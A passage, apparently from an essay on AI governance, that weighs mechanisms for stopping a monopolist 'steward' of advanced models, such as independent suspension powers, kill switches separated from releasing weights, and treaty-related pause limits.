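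Unstoppable devices therefore suit a monopoly much better than a halt. K could be about as large as L in a monopoly, whereas in a halt, staying too long would probably be less terrible than ending too soon.

The override also doesn't have to belong to the steward. A body that gained nothing from delay could have the power to suspend a handover once, for six months, after publishing its reasons. This is close to Waldron's preference for delay over disability, and it would give an honest steward time to present evidence of a new danger. But the suspension would catch only mistakes that somebody could discover within six months.

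The founders could also separate stopping the steward from releasing what it controls. A kill switch can end a monopolist's use of its models without giving the weights to anyone or lifting the limits on other developers. If the finding that triggered the switch was false, the world would lose some months of service from those models, which might be serious for hospitals that depended on them, but it wouldn't face an open race. A tightly binding mechanism could stop the steward immediately, while a slower procedure determined who could build or run such models next. The pause couldn't last long if a country outside the treaty was close to building its own models.
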